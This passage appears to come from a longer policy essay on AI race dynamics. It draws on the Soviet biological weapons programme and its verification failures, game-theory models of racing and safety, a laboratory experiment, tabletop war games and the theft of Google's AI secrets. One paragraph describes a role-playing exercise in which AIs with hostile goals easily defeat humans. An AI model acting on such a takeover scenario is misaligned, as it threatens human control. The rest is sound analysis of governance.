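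Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on meat from infected animals. Posters warned people against uninspected meat, and police at checkpoints burned what they found in vehicles coming from the south. The military did not tell even the local health authorities what had happened. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, doctors might have saved more lives if they had known. Victims most often fell ill nine or ten days after breathing in the spores, and one fell ill after 43 days. That left time to offer antibiotics to everyone who had been downwind, but health teams instead gave them to patients' households.

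Reports reached Western newspapers early in 1980. American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted messages from the previous spring. According to the National Security Archive, they found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and a visit to the city by the defence minister. The Soviet government maintained its account, and in 1988 it sent two doctors to present it in the United States. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and several colleagues thought the account plausible but wanted more evidence.

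In May 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, a newspaper quoted President Yeltsin, who had been Sverdlovsk's party chief in 1979, as saying that the KGB had admitted that the outbreak had a military cause. Meselson's team arrived in Sverdlovsk the next month. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team worked from a list of the dead, gravestones, pathologists' notes and interviews with families. They mapped where 66 patients had probably spent their days in the first week of April. Sixty of them were in a narrow strip running about four kilometres from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

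Five victims who lived and worked outside the strip had attended classes for army reservists inside it, and the classes began on 2 April. Airport records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and seldom did so again that month. The team calculated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores escaped.

The leak is weaker evidence that racing makes people careless. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a claim that Soviet biologists put performance before safety because they feared the Americans might catch up. That is hard to reconcile with Zilinskas's account, in which the biologists thought they were behind, and nothing in Alibekov's account suggests that anyone forgot the filter because of a deadline. The programme also had accidents before it had an American rival. In 1937 the deputy director of the army's biological institute caught plague in an experiment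 and carried it to Moscow, where he and two other people died.

### Visits that could not settle the question

The West learned how large the programme was in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. American and British leaders and diplomats pressed Moscow to shut it down as many as fifteen times, by Leitenberg's count. Gorbachev knew about the programme and denied it. Internal documents described in History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show that the Soviet leaders debated the cover-up among themselves.

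Gorbachev allowed a joint American and British team to visit four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. David Kelly, a British weapons inspector, described the visit in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). The two sides had spent so long negotiating the terms that the institutes had time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk the hosts cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories. Technical staff at Koltsovo admitted to research on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad the hosts told the visitors that a milling machine was for grinding salt.

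A Soviet team toured American sites that December and saw rusting equipment from before 1969. The team concluded that the United States was keeping a weapons capability in reserve.

In September 1992, after Yeltsin had admitted the programme's existence, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site at 24 hours' notice. At three of the four Russian sites they chose, inspectors found signs of weapons work since 1975, such as large-scale production in hardened buildings and space for munitions-filling lines. But the Russians defined each site by its legal boundary, which kept the inspectors out of suspicious buildings next door.

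Russia's return visits alarmed the whole American drug industry. Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before it would let the Russians in, though Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to harm its business.

The three governments never agreed on how to visit military laboratories, and the talks ended in 1996. Leitenberg reported in 2014 that Russia's three military biological laboratories were still closed to outsiders. American and European programmes that paid to convert civilian plants to peaceful work produced more access than the agreement did. Through them, outsiders could visit the plants and confirm what they were now doing.

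### The protocol that Washington rejected

Other members of the Convention had meanwhile been negotiating a protocol to add the missing checks. After nearly seven years they had a 210-page draft that combined declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected cheating. Its supporters wanted any government considering cheating to be less confident of hiding it, though they did not expect inspectors to catch every violation.

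On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said that no changes could make it acceptable. *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (Mahley, 2001) says the draft would put national security and confidential business information at risk without improving anyone's ability to verify compliance. According to the Arms Control Association, he also argued that inspectors would have almost no chance of finding anything useful in a country that was cheating. The visits to Russia partly supported his argument, although inspectors there had seen enough to know that their hosts were lying.

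The United States also had its own research to protect. *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says* (Kellerhals, 2001) makes clear that the defence secrets at stake included preparations against biological attack. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) cites diplomats who said that Washington had left some of this defensive work out of its annual declarations under the Convention. Lawful work of this kind can look like a weapons programme from outside. Inspection thorough enough to tell the two apart exposes secrets, and proposals for checking AI have to solve the same problem.

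The talks might have failed even without Mahley, because some other governments were holding out for terms that would have weakened the treaty. Not everyone accepts that biology is impossible to monitor. Amy Smithson, a weapons specialist, told Congress that United Nations inspectors had used routine inspections to expose Iraq's secret programme, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Amy Smithson Testifies before Congress on Biological Weapon Threats*. But Iraq had to admit the inspectors because it had just lost a war.

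### What carries over to AI

States may still have an incentive to race in secret under an agreement that nobody can check. The agreement can even strengthen that incentive, because a state that cheats while its rival complies gains a weapon the rival neither has nor expects. Zilinskas lists the good chance of keeping the programme secret among Moscow's reasons for going ahead. Inspection might not have stopped the programme, though, because a Soviet government determined to have these weapons could have refused to sign.

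The United States gave up its biological weapons before the treaty and did not resume making them, although nobody inspected it either. After 1969 there was no race in the full sense. Soviet planners who believed the briefings were competing with an American programme that no longer existed, much as the Manhattan Project had competed with a German bomb effort that barely existed.

Biological weapons are also unusually easy to hide. The same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, and less than a gram of spores killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk. Training the largest AI models is harder to hide because it takes buildings full of chips and a lot of electricity, which a rival's satellites can find. But satellites had photographed Compound 19 too, and the pictures could not show what its staff were making. A rival could likewise use a picture of a data centre to roughly estimate its computing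 power, but not to learn what the model inside can do or whether it has failed a safety test. A government could therefore hide an AI accident much more easily than the data centre where it happened.

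## Formal models: when rivals cut safety and what knowing about each other changes

In some formal models of a race, disaster becomes more likely when each side knows more about how the other is doing. The mistakes that the Americans and the Soviets made about their rivals suggest the opposite, that such knowledge would make a race safer. The models replace governments with players who pursue fixed goals under exact rules, so they show what follows from a given set of assumptions but cannot predict what Washington or Beijing will do.

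### Teams that know too much

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner's safety level is s, the AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

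A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 after a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0, the team does not care who succeeds.

The paper looks for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. It does so for three states of knowledge. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

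| Case | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the model, complete ignorance is always safest, because a team that might already be ahead has less reason to take risks. It is also the least realistic case. The 2013 paper defended it on the grounds that researchers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build, but today's developers have a much better idea of where they stand.

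When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take risks, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When teams also know each other's capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind. If capabilities vary widely, a close runner-up is more likely than a field of weak teams, so public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge. With low enmity and little variation in capability, private knowledge can be more dangerous, as in the bottom row of the table.

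The number of teams also has a large effect. If the real race is between half a dozen companies, as Ó hÉigeartaigh believes, the five-team figures are more relevant.

### Two states that know they are level

In that model the highest score always wins, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck and reduce the field to two states. A state's performance k is its capability x minus its safety s, and its chance of winning is a logistic function of performance, a curve that climbs from near 0 to near 1 as its lead grows:

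Pr(i wins) = e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ))

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), and m is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. At m = 0, each side has a 50 percent chance of winning, whatever its lead. A lead of 0.2 gives a 69 percent chance of winning at m = 4 and 83 percent at m = 8. In the limit of infinite m, the best performer always wins, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

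State i's expected payoff is

sᵢ × Pr(i wins) + (1 − η) × sⱼ × Pr(j wins)

where η is enmity, the same quantity that the earlier paper called e.

Suppose two states know they are equally capable, with m = 4 and η = 1. If both choose full safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one cuts its safety to 0.8, its chance of winning rises to 69 percent and its expected payoff to 0.55. Its rival has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until the added danger from another cut cancels the gain in the chance of winning.

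To find that point, consider what a little more safety does for state i. It makes i's own technology safer, which matters only if i wins, so the benefit is Pr(i wins). It also lowers i's chance of winning by m × Pr(i wins) × Pr(j wins). Each time that costs i the race, i gives up sᵢ and gets (1 − η)sⱼ instead. At the best choice the gain equals the loss:

Pr(i wins) = m × Pr(i wins) × Pr(j wins) × [sᵢ − (1 − η)sⱼ]

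Evenly matched states each win with probability ½ and choose the same s, so the equation becomes ½ = mηs/4, which gives s = 2/(mη), capped at 1. This formula follows from the paper's payoffs, though the paper does not state it.

With decisiveness m = 4 and enmity η = 1, both states settle at a safety level of s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Each state's expected payoff is then 0.25, half of what it would be if both stayed at full safety. Doubling decisiveness to 8 raises the chance of disaster to 75 percent. Halving enmity to 0.5 while leaving m at 4 lowers the chance to zero, because a state that tolerates its rival's success has little reason to risk a disaster to prevent it.

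### When public knowledge is safer

If one state is ahead by 0.64, with m = 8 and η = 1, and both states know it, the leader wins four times in five and chooses a safety level of about 0.63. The follower chooses 0.16, lower than the 0.25 that each of two evenly matched states would choose, but it seldom wins. The chance of disaster is 47 percent, down from 75 percent when the states are evenly matched.

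Public knowledge therefore leads rivals to take fewer risks if they discover they are far apart and more if they discover they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues average over all possible pairs of states and find that decisiveness determines which effect is larger. In the case they plot (η = 0.9 and μ = 1.44), public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness, m, is below about 6 and more dangerous above that.

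The reason is that luck affects the two kinds of danger differently. When two states know they are evenly matched, they cut safety heavily if the smallest lead decides the race, but they stop quickly once luck plays a larger part, because cutting safety then does less to improve their chances of winning. When each state knows only its own capability, most of the danger comes from weak states, which know they are probably behind and keep cutting safety even as luck matters more.

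The paper associates low decisiveness with early research, when nobody knows what will work, and high decisiveness with the final stage of a race. If so, governments should be open about their capabilities early on and more guarded near the end. But nobody can measure decisiveness for AI, and a government that believes the finish is close will act as if decisiveness were high, even if it is wrong.

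The paper illustrates its results with Cold War cases. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed Americans they were a close second in space, and President Eisenhower sped up a satellite project he had not been rushing. This fits the prediction about close rivals, although the paper acknowledges that the space race was less dangerous than most.

The paper's example of harmful secrecy is weaker. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. By 1961 the Americans had learned that the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union only 4. The paper suggests that honest disclosure might have prevented the American build-up. But the paper's own figures show that the United States had more than 1,000 in 1965, so most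 of the build-up came after the Americans had discovered the mistake.

In the basic model, only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. In one extension, the loser's can too, and both states choose less safety, because each state's caution reduces only its own performance while its rival shares the benefit. A race in which several countries run dangerous AI models, whether built or stolen, is closer to this version. In another extension, states differ in how much they mind a disaster. A state that minds a great deal still cuts its safety when it faces one that minds less.

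### Followers who gamble

In these models each player sets its safety level once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that choose again in every period. Each can deploy the technology now or wait to understand it better. A state that deploys can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker one that is less likely to cause a disaster because the state understands it well. Each state's knowledge advances by chance through three levels, and a state at the top level can deploy without any danger. Both states can see each other's level.

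In this model, a follower gambles when it both dreads losing and has a decent chance of winning with the less advanced technology it already has. The paper proves that, under some restrictions on the other parameters, the outcome depends on the product of enmity and that technology's performance. If the product is high, the follower deploys the best technology it has. If it is moderate, the follower waits until it has caught up, and the danger comes then. If it is very low, both states wait for the safe version and there is no danger.

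The follower has been compared to a runner near the end of a race. A runner who is far behind gives up, and one who is neck and neck can win honestly, but one who is slightly behind can win only by cutting across the track.

A desperate and fairly capable follower therefore becomes less dangerous when it catches up, the opposite of the result in the worked example above. Catching up means something different in each model. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, it makes the contest closer, so each cut in safety has a larger effect on who wins. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, it means the follower understands more and can get the same performance with less risk.

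A thief who copies a model's weights gets its performance without the knowledge behind it. The draft excludes this case because it assumes that no state can deploy a version more powerful than its own knowledge allows. Safety methods that are stolen, or that the leader gives away, would fit the optimistic result better than stolen weights do.

In the draft's model, safer technology can also lead to more disasters. In one example with fairly low enmity, neither state deploys its most powerful version if it has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster at each attempt. Once research brings that chance below about 17 percent, both deploy it at every stage, and the overall danger rises. Further improvements then lower the danger again. The draft does not conclude that safety research is harmful, but it suggests that researchers might sometimes wait before sharing a partial improvement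 with a rival power.

### Racing despite an expected loss

Some heads of AI companies say their product might destroy humanity but keep building it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) offers an explanation that doesn't require them to be insincere. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more into speed, and AGI arrives sooner and with a higher chance of doom. Above a certain number of firms, each one races even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

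Wioletta Dziuda explained why in a UChicago Harris summary (2026). The other firms are racing, and a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result about when players deploy. The risk of catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and cancels out, so a worse catastrophe does not make anyone wait.

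Suppose a rival is certain to build an AI that has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, yours would be exactly as dangerous, and only the first AI built matters. Staying out would give up your chance at the prize without reducing the risk, so the size of the catastrophe makes no difference to your choice.

This reasoning fails if staying out of the race would lower the risk, for instance by giving the rival time to be careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms can gain by credibly committing to slower, safer development, because their competitors then slow down too. Advocates of racing deny that American restraint would have this effect on China.

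The model also complicates the case for limiting computing power. In the model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but when few firms compete they can also make it safer, because each firm has enough for both speed and safety. Bueno de Mesquita told the university that common rules might benefit the firms by easing the pressure to sacrifice safety, which would explain why some of their leaders ask for regulation.

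### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute to advocates of racing the view that states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. If this is accurate, a promise to hold back is worthless without enforcement, because each side would break it even if it were sure the other would keep it.

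Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, work out when it is accurate. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If one country accelerates alone, the slower one still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c for the extra danger. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

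(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains, before the cost of the danger, by accelerating while its rival does not. The report leaves the values open. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the left side is 2, and the payoffs look like this:

| Outcome | Small danger (c = 1) | Larger danger (c = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 6 each | 6 each |
| One accelerates alone | 7 for it, 3 for the other | 5 for it, 1 for the other |
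| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

When c is 1, a country does better by accelerating whether its rival holds back (7 versus 6) or accelerates (5 versus 3). When c is 3, a country that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too (6 versus 5), but one that expects its rival to accelerate still does better by accelerating (3 versus 1). Game theorists call this second situation a coordination game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable in it, as long as each country expects the other to make the same choice.

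The report's title therefore describes only half of its result. The other half is close to Katzke and Futerman's argument in *The Manhattan Trap*. They hold that the dangers of a race, including the end of democracy at home, are so great that each state would rather hold back if the other did.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay published on LessWrong in 2026, calculates how likely a catastrophe must be for a joint pause to be stable. Each of two players either builds superintelligence or pauses. W is the value of winning with an AI that stays under control, D is how bad a catastrophe would be, and q is the probability of that catastrophe. A player who builds alone has an expected payoff of (1 − q)W − qD, while a player who pauses along with the other gets 0. Pausing together is therefore stable if q is above W/(W + D). If a catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good,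 the threshold is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent.

The essay replied to Hunter Ash, who had written that deterrence could not work unless the chance of doom was well above 50 percent. That is true only if doom is no worse than winning is good. One commenter objected that a person who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing might value winning more than the essay allows. Officials may also think doom is far less likely than the heads of AI companies cited in the essay do.

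Stability is a weak condition, however, because each side also has to believe that the other will hold back. The payoffs in these works imply very different amounts of trust:

- Katzke and Futerman's illustrative numbers are 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for a mutual race, and 2 and 0 when one side races alone. A state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that the other will.
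- With the RAND payoffs above and c = 3, it needs to see a two in three chance.
- In the essay's model, suppose doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and losing is as bad as winning is good. At an 11 percent chance of doom, a player needs to be 90 percent sure of the other. At 20 percent, it needs to be only 44 percent sure.

The essay is right that the fear of losing never turns its stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but that fear raises the level of trust a pause requires. If losing were as bad as doom, the required level would rise from 44 percent to 80 percent.

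Katzke and Futerman give a hypothetical example of what happens without trust. An American government is 90 percent sure that it could control a superintelligence, and sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America does not. It regards Chinese dominance and human extinction as equally bad. It builds one because it prefers a 10 percent chance of extinction to a 20 percent chance of Chinese dominance.

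The two countries might also learn to cooperate over time. The RAND report considers a version in which they choose their pace in every round until AGI arrives, and earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. If AGI is a long way off, the threat of a permanent race can keep both at the slower pace, provided that they earn more in the meantime when both go slowly than when both speed up. That condition is hard to meet when companies earn more by releasing better models. The threat also works only if each country can detect that the other has sped up.

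The report acknowledges that the countries it models all know the same facts and agree about the danger. If one government thinks the danger is small and the other thinks it is large, the first will accelerate regardless, and the second will see this and accelerate too.

### Adding theft and concealment

In the models by Armstrong, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Abraham and in the LessWrong essay, players cannot steal or choose what to reveal about their capability. The rules fix what each side knows. Emery-Xu and colleagues name spying and voluntary disclosure as subjects for future work. Katzke and Futerman discuss espionage at some length, including the possibility that a follower unable to steal would attack instead, but their game does not include espionage.

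The models therefore cannot show that racing causes theft or secrecy. They also cannot show that racing reduces safety in the real world, because they assume that taking precautions slows development or that faster development adds danger. They can show how large the effect is if the assumption is right.

The model by Emery-Xu and colleagues allows a simple experiment with theft, in which the leader is 0.64 ahead, with m = 8, and the follower steals enough to draw level. Either the leader never finds out and keeps its safety where it was, or both states know and each adjusts.

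| Situation | Chance of disaster (η = 1) | Follower's payoff (η = 1) | Follower's payoff (η = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 47% | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Theft that the leader does not discover | 48% | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Theft that both states know about | 75% | 0.13 | 0.38 |

At full enmity, the theft barely changes the risk of disaster. The follower is now more likely to win, but it no longer has to be so reckless, and the leader has not yet reacted. The risk jumps when the leader learns that it has lost its lead. The pattern is similar at m = 4, where the risk is 33 percent before the theft, 28 percent after it, and 50 percent once the leader finds out. Washington's response to the Soviet bomb and Klaus Fuchs's confession fits this pattern, since American leaders sped up once they knew.

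The follower always gains from a theft that stays hidden, but it gains from a discovered theft only if enmity is high. At η = 0.5, a follower whose theft is discovered would have done better to stay behind, because the leader was being careful and the follower could tolerate the leader's success. This gives some support to the claim that rivalry makes theft more attractive, though the experiment leaves out the cost of stealing and the chance of failure. It also assumes that the leader never suspects theft. A leader who thought theft was likely would start cutting safety before it had proof.

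The effects of secrecy depend on what a government hides. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, hiding how capable its models are might make a close and decisive race safer but a more open-ended race more dangerous. Hiding whether it is racing is harmful in every version of the trust dilemma, because a pause depends on each side being confident that the other has paused. Armstrong and colleagues recognized that these two kinds of secrecy are hard to separate. They suggested that teams might keep what they know secret when enmity is high, but that this could prevent the trust that an agreement needs.

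## A laboratory experiment and 43 strategy games

The formal models assume that players work out exactly what is best for them, and there is little direct evidence of how people behave when speed and safety conflict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them anonymously and paid them according to how they did in a simple race. The players represented companies competing for technological supremacy, so any lesson for states is indirect.

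### A race for a £2 prize

In each round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Every game lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. Each round also paid between 0.6 and 2.4 points, and Unsafe always paid more than Safe.

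A winner who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a 60 percent maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 40 percent chance of losing everything. Losers faced no such risk, and a winner's setback did not affect the rival.

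If both players stick to one choice throughout, the paper's formulas give these expected earnings, in points, over an average game of nine rounds:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | One Unsafe, one Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 each | 61 each | 109 for the Unsafe player, 5 for the Safe one |
| 60% | 59 each | 27 each | 49 for the Unsafe player, 5 for the Safe one |
| 90% | 59 each | 7 each | 12 for the Unsafe player, 5 for the Safe one |

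With a 10 percent maximum, a player earns more by choosing Unsafe whatever the rival does, and two reckless players earn slightly more than two careful ones, so recklessness made sense in that group. With a maximum of 60 or 90 percent, the payoffs form a trust dilemma.

But players could change course between rounds, so mutual caution was fragile. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a player who chose Unsafe once moved half a step ahead and won the whole prize. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 60 percent, choosing Unsafe once carried a risk of about 7 percent and raised expected earnings from 59 points to 103.

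Under the 90 percent maximum, a player who matched a reckless rival in every round could expect about 7 points. A player who instead played Safe first and Unsafe from then on could expect about 17, because finishing half a step behind removed the risk of a setback. In most of the formal models, coming second gives no such protection, because a disaster is as bad for the loser as for the winner.

### Two predictions that failed

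The researchers registered their predictions in May 2024, before collecting any data. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand by which of six gambles they picked, to predict how they raced.

Neither prediction held. Participants in both groups chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time on average, and those who had picked riskier gambles chose it no more often than the rest. Of 471 recruits, 340 finished the experiment, and the main analysis covers 2,888 decisions made by 338 people from the second round onwards.

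The researchers then added the group with the 10 percent maximum, whose members chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. This difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that allow for two players in a pair influencing each other and for differences in age, sex and nationality. The groups also played months apart, and 69 percent of the people in the 10 percent group were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group.

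More than half the choices were Unsafe, which is still striking given that a winner who never chose Safe had a 90 percent chance of losing all the money at stake. That was only a couple of pounds, though, and players kept a separate £2 for taking part.

### What the researchers noticed afterwards

After these failures, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for patterns they had not predicted. Such exploratory analysis is a good source of ideas but weaker evidence than a test fixed in advance, because anyone who tries enough comparisons will find some that look significant by chance. At the usual threshold, about one comparison in twenty looks significant even when there is no real effect. A new experiment would have to confirm any pattern they found.

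The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had done so in the previous round. In the fullest regression, the odds of an Unsafe choice were then about 1.8 times as high (a log-odds coefficient of 0.607), which would raise a 50 percent chance to 65 percent.

The researchers had preregistered a different regression, which gives each pair its own baseline of recklessness. In that regression the coefficient is only 0.282 and narrowly misses significance, so part of the larger figure may come from pairs in which both players were reckless all along. The pattern is probably still real, because people copy each other in much the same way in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments.

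The paper takes its title from a second pattern, that falling behind drives unsafe development, but the evidence for it is much weaker. When both players had last chosen Safe, players who were one step behind had about a third higher odds of choosing Unsafe. This result is barely significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, however, those who were ahead were somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again. A simpler regression that averages over all these situations also finds that players in the lead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but the difference is not significant.

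Whether a player fell behind depended on how both players had played up to then, not on assignment by the experimenters, so the same habits could explain both a player's position and their next choice.

A larger gap in the design is that competition never varied. Every player had a rival and the same prize for beating that rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition made anyone less careful. That would take a comparison group with no rival or a smaller prize. Some people may have chosen Unsafe simply because it paid more in every round. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure, which may well be right, but the experiment did not test whether reducing that pressure makes people more careful.

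They also built a simulation in which players copy whichever strategies earn most. When the simulated players copy success closely, Unsafe choices are very common up to a maximum risk of about 60 percent and almost vanish above it. Real players barely reacted to the difference between 60 and 90 percent. The simulation comes closer to their behaviour when copying is weak and random experimentation is frequent, so much of what people did in the race may have been random.

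### Intelligence Rising

Players in the experiment could not steal from each other or hide anything. Each saw the other's choices, earnings, position and risk after every round. Players can steal and deceive in Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about the future of AI. The game usually has four teams, which play governments such as those of the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025).

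The game's facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. Three of them later recorded their recollections in a structured way, and they had written records for 17 of the games. Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events. Teams also deceived one another while under signed agreements. Governments that fell behind sometimes turned to military action, as Axios also reported.

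The players' readiness to steal is useful evidence, but the rules presented espionage as an available move. A real government has to recruit someone or break into a company's systems, and it faces consequences if the company finds out. The games also had no comparison group. Every team was in a race, so the record cannot show how often the same people would have stolen without one. The record would be better evidence about the follower's incentive if it showed whether teams that were behind stole more than teams that were ahead, and whether they stole more as the stakes rose.

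The facilitators may also have overestimated how common theft was. They had only their memories of 26 of the games, and a theft is easier to remember than a game in which two teams built up their own research. If theft was also common in the 17 games with written records, memory is less of a concern, but there is still no comparison group.

Players who cheated on agreements did what the Soviet government did after it signed the ban on biological weapons. The Soviet case is much stronger evidence that a state will cheat, because real officials decided to do it and continued for years. The games suggest only that people can easily see the temptation, even after a few hours in the role.

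Katzke and Futerman raised the possibility that a follower unable to steal the leader's AI might attack instead, in which case better security at American companies could make war more likely. The military attacks in the games are relevant to this possibility, but players risk little by launching a desperate attack because they know the game will end by evening and nobody will be hurt. A political leader who orders a real attack has to consider retaliation. It is also unclear from the 43 games whether theft takes the place of an attack. Facilitators could test this by running the same scenario with and without the espionage move.

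Two AI Futures tabletop exercises, from a separate series of role-playing games, ended differently when different governments wanted to slow down. In one, an American government that was unusually competent and alarmed about AI led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans easily kept control. In the other, the competent and alarmed government was China's, which found American dominance as unacceptable as human extinction, and the AIs won easily. China had much less leverage than the United States, which may explain the difference. But with only one game of each kind, the difference could also be luck, because the person playing the AIs draws the AIs' goals at random and some of the possible goals are hostile to human interests.

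### Advising the president

RAND's exercises on AGI are narrower. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which all the participants advise the American president. They first learn from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has passed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

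The participants had all read the same reports about China, but they recommended different responses. Those who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or counter China's. Those who stressed the dangers of the technology were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

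This fits Mueller's point that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI. But the exercise did not assign beliefs at random, so it does not establish that the beliefs came first. Someone who already favours a hard line on China may find it easier to believe in a decisive advantage.

Participants also wanted the government to understand advanced AI work at home and abroad, and to be able to judge quickly whether a claim to have reached AGI was true. When the other side hides its work, some of that understanding has to come from spies. Participants also saw opportunities to give American AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. If the government did so in a hurry, foreign thieves would have more to steal from a company with weak security.

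Nobody in Two Moonshots makes decisions for China, so the exercise cannot test whether the follower would steal. The scenario also includes the Chinese programme as a given, so participants had to judge whether 12 months was a believable timetable but had no reason to ask whether the race existed.

These six runs belong to a much larger series. RAND's Rich Girven wrote in October 2025 that his team had held 52 two-hour sessions in a year, using nine scenarios and totaling more than 1,400 player-hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. With that many sessions, RAND could vary one fact at a time. For example, it could tell half the groups that China's $200 billion was for AGI and the other half that it was for putting existing AI into factories, then compare how many groups in each half recommended espionage, secrecy or looser safety rules.

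## Theft from American AI companies, 2022 to 2026

Players in Intelligence Rising often stole model weights, but most publicly known thefts from real American AI companies involved other information. One engineer copied Google's plans for the data centres that train its models, and Chinese companies collected American models' answers in bulk.

### An engineer's files

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China* (2026). The files described the chips, machines and software Google uses to train large AI models. Google hoped some of the chip designs would give it an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent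 on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

Prosecutors said he began copying while a young Chinese company was courting him. Some months later the company, Rongshu, offered to make him its chief technology officer, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, and that November he pitched a product to investors in Beijing (The Wire China, 2026). Zhisuan wrote in a document that month that it only had to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Prosecutors also said that while he was in China, an intern used his Google badge to make it look as if he was at the office. He resigned in December.

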